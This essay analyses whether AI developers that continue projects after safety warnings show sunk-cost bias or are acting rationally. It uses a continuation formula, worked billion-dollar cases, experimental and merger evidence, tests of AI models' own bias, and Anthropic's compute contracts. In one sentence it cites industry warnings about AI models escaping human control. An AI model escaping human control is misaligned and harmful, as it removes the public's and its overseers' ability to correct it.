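# Sunk-cost bias or rational continuation: why AI developers carry on after warnings

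## When past spending should and should not count

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes carry on with a project after hearing credible warnings about it, some from inside the industry. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon left the industry in September 2026, accusing two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI firms to slow down a few days later. Later that month, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged world leaders to cooperate on governing a technology that might outpace humanity's ability to control it, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (Compton and Lachter, 2026). When a company keeps building while its own leaders give such warnings,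 people will naturally suspect that it has spent so much that it cannot bring itself to stop.

An AI developer that carries on after warnings may be swayed by what it has already spent. It may instead be ignoring past spending and continuing because of what it expects to earn or what it would lose by stopping. The two cases look the same from outside, but they need different remedies, since reminding a board to ignore past spending won't help if it already does.

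### Sunk, remaining and exit costs

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no present choice can recover. The finance scholar Guenzel observes that virtually every investment a firm makes involves some sunk cost. For an AI developer, the clearest example is a finished training run, the long computation that produces a model. The developer cannot recover what it spent on electricity and rented processor time. If it owns the processors, it can sell them or use them for other work, so the part of their price it could still recover is not sunk.

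The remaining cost is what the developer must still spend to finish and can avoid by stopping. An exit cost is a loss that stopping causes, such as a contract penalty or the cost of switching to another project. Exit costs are easily mistaken for sunk costs because both result from past decisions. In *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, Doody (2020) imagines opera tickets that explode if they go unused. A ticket holder who would rather stay at home has good reason to go anyway, to avoid the explosion, regardless of the ticket's price. Similarly, a penalty for cancelling a computing contract is a reason to continue, however long ago the developer signed. An instalment that falls due whether or not the project continues is not an exit cost, because stopping does not cause it. Like a sunk cost, it should not affect the decision.

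Sunk-cost bias means giving weight to a sunk cost itself when deciding whether to continue. The psychologists Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, illustrate it with a man who sits through a football game in a blizzard because he paid twelve dollars for his ticket, while his friend, who got a ticket free, stays at home. The twelve dollars are gone whether or not he goes. Arkes and Blumer also cite a US senator who argued in 1981 that to abandon a half-built waterway would be "a serious waste of funds already invested". They caution that the waterway's supporters may have had other motives. An appeal to past spending is better evidence of what the speaker expected to persuade people than of what motivated the speaker.

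Escalation of commitment means continuing or adding to a course of action after bad news about it, whatever the cause. Many writers also use the term to name a cause of that behaviour. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, defines it as a tendency to justify more investment by the investment already made, and gives "sunk-cost fallacy" as another name for it. Under that definition, calling a decision escalation already means calling it biased, which rules out asking whether it was rational.

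There are good grounds for distinguishing escalation, the commitment of more resources to a failing project, from sunk-cost bias. In *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988) simulated how managers recommit resources to a project, and escalation occurred although no simulated decision-maker made an error. *The effects of feedback equivocality on escalation of commitment*, a laboratory study, points to ambiguous feedback as another cause. Its subjects had repeated chances to spend money on marketing a software product. Some received clear feedback in the first phase and others ambiguous feedback, and in the second phase everyone received bad news. Only those who had received ambiguous feedback escalated, and giving subjects a standard for judging the results weakened the effect. People who cannot tell whether a project is failing may keep paying for it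 without any attachment to what they have already spent, and early warnings about AI are seldom clear.

### The continuation rule

Four quantities are enough to state the choice. Let V be the value of the project to the decision-maker if completed, R the remaining cost, E the exit cost and S the sunk cost. If the project might fail, V is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Continuing is then worth V − R from today onward, and stopping is worth −E. An unbiased decision-maker continues if

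V − R > −E.

The comparison leaves out S because subtracting the same amount from both options cannot change which is larger. If we count from the project's first day, continuing yields V − R − S and stopping yields −E − S.

A biased decision-maker continues if

V − R + λS > −E,

where λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the weight given to the past. The parameter comes from computer science. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan introduced it in *Planning with Multiple Biases* (2017) as a mental cost of abandoning a task, proportional to everything spent on it so far. In the later model of Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias*, an agent continues when its expected payoff from doing so exceeds −λ times its sunk cost. That model has no exit cost; with E added, the condition becomes the one above. At λ = 0 there is no bias. At λ = 1 the decision-maker feels every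 past dollar as a dollar that stopping would lose. Kleinberg and colleagues call the range from 0 to 1 perhaps the more natural one, though their mathematics allows larger values.

Their example is a slot machine that pays $10 with probability 1/3. The first round costs a promotional $3, and the second costs $4. The first round is worth playing because the expected prize is $3.33, but the second loses 67 cents on average. A player with λ = 1/3 who has just lost $3 feels quitting as a $1 loss, and so plays again. A player who foresees this weakness does better by refusing the first round, because the two rounds together lose about 11 cents on average.

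Foreseeing one's own bias matters even more over a long project. *Sequential Selling with Sunk Cost Bias* (Kawase and Nakayoshi, 2026) studies an owner who pays a holding cost every day until a sale. In one example, the owner must sell within twelve days, offers are spread evenly from 0 to 8, each day costs 1, and λ = 1. An unbiased owner makes an expected profit of 5.00. An owner who foresees the growing bias sells early and makes 4.76. An owner who is biased today but expects not to be tomorrow makes only 3.12. This owner's asking price rises with the accumulated costs until, from the sixth day, it exceeds any possible offer, and only the deadline forces a sale. A board that approves one more training run and promises to judge the results objectively afterwards is in this last owner's position if it has the bias.

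Past spending can still matter to an unbiased decision-maker, one without a positive λ, through its effects on V, R or E. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that it is often rational to take sunk costs into account because of the information they carry, concern for reputation, or limits on money and time. For instance, if a project has taken three times as long as planned, its managers can learn something about how long the rest will take, and so about R. A developer that has used up most of its budget may have too little left to start anything else.

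Past spending may count for someone who cares about the past. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), points out that a person may prefer that other people's sacrifices not be in vain. Doody goes further, arguing that it is reasonable to want a life story in which one's earlier choices do not look like mistakes, and that carrying on sometimes serves this wish. These arguments have some force for a founder deciding what to do with a life's work, but much less for a company that invests other people's money. Doody concedes that honouring sunk costs is irrational for someone whose primary desire is to make as much money as possible. A newer defence, by Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie, rests on incomplete preferences. As the business school IESE summarises it, people who have no settled preference between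 two options may rationally stick with the one they chose, for the sake of consistency. That could excuse persistence when the options are hard to compare, but not once the decision-maker agrees that stopping is better.

### One project, two warnings

Suppose a developer has spent 6 billion dollars on an AI model (S = 6). Finishing it will take 2 billion more (R = 2), and cancelling it will cost 1 billion in penalties and switching costs (E = 1). In case A, the developer receives a warning, revises its forecast, and still expects the finished model to be worth 5 billion (V = 5). In case B, the warning is more serious and cuts the expected value to 0.5 billion (V = 0.5).

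| Billions of dollars | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Value if completed (V) | 5 | 0.5 |
| Continuing (V − R) | 3 | −1.5 |
| Stopping (−E) | −1 | −1 |
| Unbiased choice | Continue | Stop |
| Weight on the past needed to continue | None | λ above 1/12 |

The project in Case A is worth completing, even though it was a poor investment. Finishing leaves the developer 3 billion dollars down over the project's life, while stopping leaves it 7 billion down. Finishing would still look bad in a newspaper, because the developer will have spent 8 billion in all to get something worth 5 billion, and anyone who adds up the whole bill will conclude that it is wasting more money on a failed project.

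On Doody's definition, a person honours sunk costs by choosing one option while being disposed, "holding all else fixed", to choose the other had the costs not been sunk. The remaining cost is one of the things to hold fixed, so the test for bias is whether the developer would pay 2 billion for a model worth 5 billion if someone gave it the half-finished work for free, with the same cancellation penalties attached. It would in case A but not in case B. Asking whether the developer would start the same project today is a poor test because it changes the remaining cost. In case A the developer would not start today, but only because a newcomer would have to pay the full 8 billion.

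In case B, continuing is worse than stopping by half a billion dollars. The bias closes that gap once 6λ exceeds 0.5, so the developer continues if λ is above 1/12, or only about eight cents on each past dollar. Even if V fell to zero, the developer would still continue with a λ above 1/6. The threshold is low because the project is so far along. If the same warning had arrived after the first billion, with $7 billion still to spend, λ would have had to exceed 5.5. An overrun lowers the threshold further. If the developer spends its $2 billion and finds that it still needs $2 billion more, S has grown to 8 and the threshold drops to 1/16. Late in an expensive project, then, even a slight bias can lead the developer to continue when it should stop, and an early warning is much more likely to be heeded.

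### Manager, company and society

The comparison so far counts only the developer's own gains and losses. If the finished model in case A also has a 10% chance of doing 100 billion dollars' worth of damage to others, the external harm, meaning the expected damage that falls on people other than the decision-maker, is 10 billion dollars. Both figures are illustrative, but ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes warnings from the AI industry about models escaping human control. If the company will never have to pay for the external harm, continuing is still better for it than stopping, by 3 to −1. When everyone's losses are counted, continuing is worth 3 − 10 = −7, and stopping is far better.

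The sum leaves out benefits to others, such as what users gain beyond the price they pay. Those benefits would have to exceed 6 billion to reverse the result. The sum also counts the whole exit cost as a loss to society, which makes stopping look slightly worse than it is, because a penalty that one firm pays to another is only a transfer. If there are no benefits to others, continuing becomes the worse choice for society once the chance of disaster passes 4%.

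Nobody in this version of case A is biased. The directors could give past spending no weight (λ = 0) and still endanger the public for coherent commercial reasons. The charge that AI companies are irrational can be true without the charge that they are dangerous, and vice versa, though much commentary conflates the two.

A similar gap can exist inside the company. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989), in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, begin with a department manager who buys expensive equipment, soon learns of cheaper equipment for the same work, and refuses to switch so as not to "waste the investment already made". They explain such refusals by reputation and by private information, meaning what a decision-maker knows about a project that outsiders do not. In Case B, for example, continuing costs the company half a billion dollars more than stopping. A manager who owns a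 thousandth of the shares bears half a million of that. If cancellation would cost the manager more than half a million in pay and prospects, continuing is rational for the manager but bad for the company. An outsider who treated the company as a single decision-maker would wrongly infer a λ above 1/12.

Calling a decision to continue "rational" therefore requires saying whether it is rational for the manager, the company or society. Society does not make decisions in the way a manager or company does, so "rational for society" means rational when everyone's gains and losses are counted.

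### Mistaken optimism

A developer can also go wrong by applying the rule correctly to a false number. Suppose the true position is case B, but the directors disbelieve the warning and still put V at 5. They compare 3 with −1 and continue. This is not sunk-cost bias, because they give no weight to the 6 billion already spent, but their reasoning is still unsound because it relies on a wrong estimate of V. A smaller error could also keep the project going, since any estimate of V above 1 billion favours continuing.

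Flyvbjerg distinguishes two sources of such numbers: optimism bias, in which planners overestimate benefits and underestimate costs without noticing, and strategic misrepresentation, in which someone deliberately distorts a forecast to win approval or funds. The person who inflates the forecast may know the truth, while the board that relies on it is misled. Flyvbjerg expects deliberate distortion to dominate in large projects that top management watches closely, and the biggest AI models fit that description.

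Optimism and sunk-cost bias can be hard to distinguish in practice, because past spending may itself influence the forecast. When Arkes and Blumer asked people to rate a doomed aircraft project's chance of financial success, those told that their company had already paid for most of it gave an average of 41 out of 100, against 34 among those told that it had spent nothing yet. Arkes and Blumer could not say whether the higher estimates led people to continue or served to justify a decision they had already made. The distinction still matters because it affects how directors respond to a warning. Those who continue only because they believe that V is 5 will stop once somebody convinces them that it is 0.5, while those with a λ above 1/12 can accept the lower figure and carry on.

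The same kind of error can affect the estimate of harm. If the directors in case A put the chance of disaster at 1% when it is really 10%, they will count 1 billion in external harm instead of 10 billion, and conclude in good faith that finishing the model is best for everyone.

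## Evidence that past spending biases decisions

In case B, a developer that gave each past dollar a weight of about eight cents would finish a project it should abandon. We need evidence to tell whether people who run companies give past spending even that much weight. Psychologists have studied how past spending affects decisions since the 1970s, mostly by asking students about imaginary projects. The best evidence on real companies is much more recent.

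### Self-justification, waste and loss

The oldest explanation is self-justification, the idea that people keep investing because stopping would mean admitting that their earlier decision was wrong. Staw (1976) tested this in *Knee-deep in the big muddy* with business students who played a financial executive. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. All of them then learned how that division had done and split another $20 million between the two divisions. Students gave the most to the original division when they had chosen it themselves and it had then done badly.

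Arkes and Blumer prefer a simpler explanation, that people don't want to appear wasteful. They asked people to imagine owning two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and having to throw one away. Most had no preference, but 21 would eat the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 dinner. Self-justification can't easily explain this, because neither purchase was a mistake.

The economist Richard Thaler (1980) looked instead to the way people feel losses. He drew on prospect theory, in which a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases (loss aversion), and each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. The second property does most of the work. Take the man with the twelve-dollar football ticket, and suppose that the blizzard would exactly cancel his pleasure in the game, so that with a free ticket he wouldn't mind either way. Let v(g) be the value he puts on the game,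 c the unpleasantness of the storm in dollars, p the price of the ticket, and L(x) the pain of losing x dollars. Having paid, he goes if

v(g) − L(c + p) > −L(p).

Suppose a man has paid $12 to see a game that would give him 2 units of pleasure, and going through a storm to get there is as bad as losing another $4. If pain grows with the square root of the loss, the storm alone would cause 2 units of pain and cancel out the pleasure of the game. But he has also lost the $12, which causes about 3.5 units of pain if he stays at home. If he goes, the combined loss of $16 causes 4 units of pain, and the pleasure of the game reduces that to 2. He therefore goes, because the storm adds only about half a unit to the pain he already feels.

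These explanations differ on who will have the bias. If self-justification is the cause, replacing the person who made the original decision should remove the bias. A dislike of waste or losses could also affect a successor who thinks of the money as the company's own.

### Planes and theatre tickets

In Arkes and Blumer's best-known question, the respondent is president of an airline company that has put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. When the project is 90% complete, a rival starts selling a plane that is also invisible to radar, but faster and cheaper to run. Of the 48 people asked whether to spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish the project, 41 said yes. Another 60 people read that the company had spent nothing yet, and that an employee was proposing to build such a plane with the last $1 million of the research budget. Only 10 agreed.

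The second group may have assumed that a plane developed for $1 million would be poor, so Arkes and Blumer raised the figure in that version to $10 million. Again, 10 out of 60 said yes. Neither comparison fully isolates the sunk cost. The first keeps the remaining cost the same but may suggest a worse plane, while the second matches the planes but makes the remaining cost ten times higher for the second group. A cleaner test would offer a nearly finished $10 million plane for $1 million. Still, these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap between 85% and 17%.

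When Arkes and Blumer told the story about "Acme Airlines" instead of "you", 37 of 58 people wanted to finish the plane. The majority was smaller than in the "you" version, which fits self-justification, but people with nothing to justify still showed a strong effect.

Their question about ski trips is less convincing. People imagined that they had bought two nonrefundable trips for the same weekend, one to Michigan for $100 and one to Wisconsin for $50, and that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. Of 61 people, 33 chose Michigan. But when others imagined winning a free trip to either place, 44 of 86 also chose the one worth $100, so some people may take a high price as a sign of quality. Training in economics made no difference. About a third of students chose Michigan, whether they had never taken an economics course or were in one that had just covered sunk costs.

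Arkes and Blumer ran an experiment at the Ohio University Theater to see whether the effect occurs outside questionnaires. The first 60 people to ask for a season ticket were randomly assigned to pay the normal price of $15 or to get a discount of $2 or $7. Six people who had come as couples were excluded, leaving 54. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

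This is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The differences in the first half are significant at the usual threshold only on a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that the effect can go only one way. If the bias were proportional to the sunk cost, the $7 group should also have attended less than the $2 group, but it did not. Arkes and Blumer split the season because they thought the discounts might matter more in one half, but over the whole season the discounts made no significant difference. Friedman and colleagues, quoted in the writer Gwern's essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, add that they knew of no attempt to repeat the experiment.

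### Meta-analyses and replications

*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014), a meta-analysis, pooled about 100 estimates from earlier studies and found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations. This means that a typical person who has already paid leans towards continuing more strongly than about 69% of people who have not. The average effect was 0.58 for decisions about using something already bought, such as a theatre ticket, and 0.44 for decisions about putting more money into an unfinished project, the kind an AI developer faces. The difference between the two averages is not statistically significant.

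The effect weakened over time for things already bought but strengthened for projects. Familiarity with economics made no significant difference in either case. However, the results varied far more than chance would explain, most studies used hypothetical scenarios, and only three samples consisted of non-students with economic experience. The average of 0.44 is therefore a poor guide to how a board behaves. Wang and Keil's earlier *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pooled 20 experiments and found a large effect, which was larger for information technology projects than for others.

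*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) looks beyond sunk costs, reviewing more than 35 years of research on what leads to escalation of commitment. Gwern takes the review to show that escalation covers behaviours that vary in how rational they are, from protecting one's image to acting on poor information.

Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed success. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study with methods fixed in advance, found partial support. Martens and Orzen, in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (2021), ran a new experiment inspired by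 Staw's and concluded that a mixture of prospect theory and self-justification best explained their findings.

Studies that observe behavior instead of relying on questionnaires have sometimes found no sunk-cost effect. Ashraf and colleagues sold a water purifier to households in Zambia at varying prices and found no consistent sign that those who paid more used it more. Gwern describes two studies of mosquito nets in Africa with the same result. In one of them, households that ignored the price of their own nets still showed the bias when they answered hypothetical questions. In a computer game by Friedman and colleagues, players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure, and most ignored the price of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging.

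Other experiments with real stakes did find a sunk-cost effect. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one, and 23% refused. About a third of the effect came from the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it. In *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) studied mental effort instead of money. Participants solved arithmetic problems to advance imaginary projects, and in two experiments 84% and 92% were more willing to tackle another problem if they had already solved one for the same project. But they had also spent more time on those projects and had chosen to start them, so effort may not be the whole reason.

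People in experiments often give weight to sunk costs, but not reliably enough to assume that executives do the same when they are handling large sums and have professional advice.

### A natural experiment in mergers

Past investment and persistence are often correlated in company records, but people who pay more for something usually wanted it more to begin with. Basketball teams, for example, give more playing time to players they chose early in the draft. This could be sunk-cost bias, or the coaches may have started with a high opinion of those players and revised it slowly.

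Guenzel, in *In Too Deep* (*Journal of Finance*, 2025), avoids the problem by studying prices that change after the buyer has committed. In a fixed-share merger, the buyer agrees to pay with a set number of its own shares. Suppose it promises 10 million shares when they trade at $10, for a price of $100 million. Completing the deal takes 105 days on average. If the shares have risen to $11 by then, the buyer pays $110 million, and if they have fallen to $9, it pays $90 million for the same business.

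The buyer's shares might rise because investors have learned something good about the merger, which would be a sound reason to keep the business. Guenzel therefore uses only the part of the movement that comes from the stock market as a whole. This is the market's return between agreement and completion, minus its normal return, adjusted for how strongly the buyer's industry moves with the market. With ΔR as the result, the cost shock is

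ΔC = ΔR × (fraction paid in shares) × (deal value ÷ buyer's market value).

If a buyer is paying entirely in shares for a business a tenth of its own size, and an unexpected market rise lifts its share price by 10%, the shock to the cost of the deal is 1% of the buyer's market value.

An unbiased manager later deciding whether to sell the business has no reason to consider this shock. In Guenzel's model, a biased manager sells only if the gain from selling exceeds κ (kappa) times the price paid, where κ plays the same role as λ in the continuation rule. The biased manager will therefore be slower to sell a business that the market happened to make more expensive to buy.

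Guenzel compared deals from the same year that were exposed to different market movements. The sample contains 279 acquisitions that US public companies later sold off in full, and a matched set that they did not sell. The median purchase cost $99 million. Compared with a market movement at the 25th percentile, one at the 75th raised the cost of the deal by 1.28% of the buyer's market value and lowered the rate at which buyers later sold the business by 8–9%.

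A rising market might also change business conditions in ways that make a company keep an acquisition. If so, market movements should predict whether the company later sells it, even when they don't affect the price. Guenzel ran two placebo tests of this and found no effect in either. The first used market movements from just after completion, when the price was final. The second used fixed-dollar mergers, in which the number of shares adjusts to keep the dollar price constant. It included only 91 deals, so its null result is less informative than the first test's.

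Guenzel acknowledges that neither placebo test can show whether a higher price affects the buyer in some other way, because the actual price stayed the same in both. Comparing results before and after the chief executive changed helps address this. An interquartile increase in cost lowered the rate of sale by 13% while the chief executive who made the purchase was still in office, and by 7% after that person left. Across specifications, the effect shrank by 30–50%. A change in the acquired business or its industry would not depend on who was chief executive. The drop also supports self-justification, although the remaining 7% suggests that some of the bias may stay with the company. That estimate is imprecise, and in one specification it is not statistically significant.

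Chief executives might also ignore sunk costs themselves but keep an expensive purchase to protect their careers, because they expect their boards to count those costs. Guenzel reasons that this should matter most to young chief executives, who have the longest to live with a damaged reputation, but the effect was no stronger among them. It was stronger in smaller companies, at 16% in the smallest quarter, 12% in the middle half and 8% in the largest quarter. Guenzel assumes that chief executives of smaller companies are less sophisticated on average. This evidence makes the career explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the groups are small and age is a rough measure of career concerns. An older executive may care a great deal about leaving with a good reputation.

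Two other rational explanations are weaker. Managers can't have learned anything about the acquired business from a swing in the whole market, and the swing didn't use up their budget, because the buyer paid in shares and kept its cash. In fact, the effect was about twice as large in companies with easy access to finance as in those without, perhaps because a company short of money has to sell a failing business whatever its chief executive wants. AI developers that can raise billions may therefore be more prone to this bias than companies short of money.

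### How large the bias is

Guenzel's result is good evidence that the bias exists among chief executives, including experienced ones. It also suggests that the bias mostly changes decisions that were already close. If a company had a 10% chance of selling a business in a given year, an increase in cost from the 25th to the 75th percentile would lower that to just over 9%. A slump in the acquired business's industry has a much larger effect, raising the rate of sale by nearly 50%. Among businesses that the market had made more expensive and that the buyer eventually sold, Guenzel estimates that the bias delayed the sale by an average of 87 days and a median of 38.

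The 8–9% figure is the effect of a fairly small difference in sunk costs, not the total effect of having them. If the effect kept growing at the same rate, a shock of 10% of the buyer's market value would cut the rate of sale almost by half. But that shock is far larger than in the typical deal, and nobody knows whether each dollar carries the same weight as sunk costs grow. An AI developer may have sunk much more than 10% of its value into a model. The study therefore does not directly estimate the bias in such a company, though it does make it hard to argue that there is none.

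The harm from delaying is also uncertain. Shares of the companies that delayed selling did 3.9% worse than their industry over the estimated delay. The delay may have caused this, but poor performance may equally have led to the sale. Guenzel presents the figure as suggestive and lacks the cash-flow records needed to tell which explanation is right.

### The sceptical case

Gwern doubts that sunk-cost bias explains the famous failures of large organisations. The Anglo-French supersonic airliner Concorde gave the bias one of its names, the "Concorde fallacy". According to an account Gwern quotes, the British government privately regarded the aircraft as a commercial disaster and almost cancelled it, but political and legal obstacles kept the British and French governments in the project. Carrying on was in the interest of the politicians and officials involved.

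The field evidence is also thin, according to the essay. One study of small firms found that founders put more money into struggling companies than owners who had bought theirs, but only for the first year or two, and it did not show that they lost anything by doing so. Another found that companies were more likely to cancel projects after the top manager left, which could reflect office politics. People who do badly on sunk-cost questions also hardly seem to suffer for it, since their scores correlate only weakly, at about 0.13, with a list of bad outcomes that includes bankruptcy and missed flights. Several experiments found that spelling out the costs of continuing is often enough to remove the effect, so what looks like an attachment to past spending may just be a failure to think about those costs.

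Guenzel answers much of this. Coalitions and office politics can keep a bad acquisition alive, but there is no obvious reason why their effect would be stronger when the stock market had risen in the three months before completion. Guenzel's finding about departing chief executives also goes beyond the earlier one about departing managers. New leaders might sell more of their predecessors' purchases for many reasons, but Guenzel shows that they respond less to the accidental part of the price. Thoughtlessness is also an unlikely explanation, because chief executives rarely forget to consider whether to sell a $99 million business.

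The essay's argument about Concorde still holds, though. Guenzel shows that the bias shifts the timing of some corporate sales, but not that it is the main cause of any particular disaster. Evidence on research projects, which resemble AI development more closely than acquisitions do, is only suggestive. Gwern's demand for proof of harm also remains largely unmet.

### AI models as decision-makers

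Companies now use AI models to advise on decisions and sometimes to make them. A model trained on human writing might have learned the sunk-cost bias from it, or learned to avoid the bias from textbook warnings.

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) gave Staw's task to OpenAI's o4-mini. Acting alone, the model gave a failing division slightly less of the $20 million when it had chosen that division itself ($4.65 million on average) than when a predecessor had ($5.18 million). Staw's students had done the reverse. As an adviser, the model never endorsed an executive's plan to reinvest in a failing division in 500 trials.

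The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision. Barkett and colleagues report escalation in 46% of trials when one copy was in charge and the other advised, and in 99% when the two were equals. However, the published figures are inconsistent. They give the average share going to one of the divisions as 0.46 in the first arrangement, 0.99 in the second and 0.49 overall, when the overall figure should be about 0.73. The result would be alarming for companies that let teams of AI agents make decisions together, but it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

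In a final experiment, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over twenty years. On average, it gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues rightly treat this as escalation of commitment, but it need not be sunk-cost bias. The prompt also gave the executive stock options tied to the division, an insecure job, a divorce and a child's college fees. A person in that position could have selfish, forward-looking reasons to favour the division, and the model may have been playing the part accurately.

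Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, put the radar-blank plane question to Jev, a model from TypeSafe that returns a choice and a set of probabilities for other software to use. Jev rejected the investment in all 2,000 responses, with and without past spending, in both the original story and a rewritten version, whereas most of Arkes and Blumer's respondents had wanted to finish the plane. Past spending still raised the average probability that Jev gave to investing, from 1% to between 6% and 7% in the original story and from zero to about 9% in the rewritten one.

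Earlier tests of other models also disagree. Imperatrice and colleagues cite a 2025 test that found little sensitivity to sunk costs and a 2026 test in which the strength and even the direction of the effect varied between models. A company therefore can't assume that its AI adviser has the bias or lacks it, and checking only the recommendation may not be enough. If a program sent an investment to a human for approval whenever Jev put its probability above 5%, the airline's plane project would reach a human if $10 million had already been spent but not if nothing had, although Jev answered "no" both times.

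## Remaining costs, exit costs and the value of learning more

Past spending can change what even an unbiased decision-maker should do next, most simply by lowering the remaining cost. With 7 billion dollars left to pay and an exit cost of 1 billion, the developer in cases A and B should carry on only if it expects the model to be worth more than 6 billion. With 2 billion left to pay, that threshold falls to 1 billion. Once the remaining cost is below the exit cost, finishing even a worthless model is cheaper than cancelling it. A warning that would justify cancelling a project in its first year may therefore not justify cancelling it in its third, even if the developer ignores the money already spent.

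Past spending also leaves a developer with less money and time, the limits that McAfee and colleagues mention. Suppose the developer in case A started with 10 billion dollars and has 4 billion left. It could now build a better model that would cost 5 billion and be worth 10 billion. Even after paying 1 billion to cancel the old project, it would gain 4 billion by switching, against 3 billion by finishing. But switching takes 6 billion in cash, so it finishes the old model. This reason holds only for a developer that can't borrow, since a lender who believed its figures would supply the missing 2 billion, though a developer short of time would find it harder to get more.

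### Past spending as a reminder

A newcomer to a project can also learn from how much has already been spent on it. Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, model an investor who estimates a project's value, pays to start it, and only later learns what finishing will cost. An investor who remembers the estimate can ignore the starting cost, but one who has forgotten it can infer from a high starting cost that the project was expected to return a lot. A higher sunk cost is then a reason to finish, which Baliga and Ely call the Concorde effect.

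Companies forget in this sense when the people who made a forecast leave. When Lou Gerstner took over IBM in 1993, he decided to carry out his predecessor's restructuring plan before trying alternatives. Baliga and Ely consider this a sensible response to lost information, because the plan reflected things his predecessor had known and Gerstner did not.

The same reasoning can count against continuing. A project that was expensive to start may also be expensive to run. In a survey that Baliga and Ely cite, petroleum geologists became less willing to keep exploring as the number of dry wells rose. In one of Baliga and Ely's numerical examples, the discouraging inference is stronger for small projects and the encouraging one is stronger for large projects.

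They tested the theory on 100 business students, who each considered 20 imaginary projects for real money. A project was worth 7 or 12 points, cost 1 or 6 to start, and cost 1 or 10 to finish. The students made all their starting decisions before deciding which projects to finish. By then they could hardly remember the details, and for some projects the screen showed both 7 and 12 without indicating which was correct.

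A careful student won't start a project that is worth 7 and costs 6 to start, because it can at best break even. A student who later finds that he paid 6 can therefore infer that the project is worth 12, and should pay 10 to finish it. If he paid only 1, he can't infer the project's value. It is then worth 9.5 on average, so paying 10 to finish it is a mistake.

Among students who had to rely on memory, 43% paid the 10 points after a starting cost of 6, compared with 34% after a starting cost of 1, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.18). But when the screen showed that the project was certainly worth 12, so that everyone should have finished, 58% did so after paying 6 and 90% after paying 1. Students who didn't have to rely on memory were therefore less likely to finish projects that had already cost more. Having to rely on memory shifted this difference by 41 percentage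 points in the other direction, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

This supports the idea that people use past spending as a substitute for memory, but not that they do it well, because students who had made the inference would always have finished after paying 6. It also shows that sunk costs can make people stop too soon.

Inferring a model's value from past spending is of limited use to an AI developer. A director who joins a company and finds 6 billion dollars already spent on a model may reasonably suppose that somebody expected it to be valuable. But the director can probably read the original forecast, which may have been too optimistic. More importantly, the spending reflects what people believed before the warning, so it does not help the director judge how far the warning should change that belief.

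### Money spent and money promised

Anthropic's preparations for a public share sale make it possible to compare what a leading developer has spent with what it has promised to spend. In a filing of 2 November 2026, the company put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion.

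Anthropic has spent much less of its investors' money. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Its total spending is more than the $10 billion difference, because its customers have paid many of its bills, but it is still small compared with $895 billion. The argument that Anthropic has too much money at stake to stop therefore depends mainly on its commitments.

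Promised money can be a remaining cost, an exit cost or neither, depending on the contract. The table's terms for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from the November filing, as reported in Sean's (2026) *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Those for the chip company Broadcom and Elon Musk's xAI come from a confidential September draft, as reported in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

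| Supplier | Billions of dollars | Terms for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least 121.3 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | Same, and no cancellation unless Amazon commits a serious breach |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | No cancellation except for a breach or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| Broadcom (leases) | About 161.2 | No cancellation by either side except on default |
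| xAI | Up to 84.5 | Anthropic can mostly cancel at 90 days' notice |

Most of the xAI money is a remaining cost, since Anthropic can avoid paying it by stopping. The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, $276.2 billion in all, fall due whether or not Anthropic trains another model, so they should not affect that decision, even though Anthropic hasn't spent the money yet. None of the exceptions to those contracts that Sean lists would apply if Anthropic halted for safety reasons.

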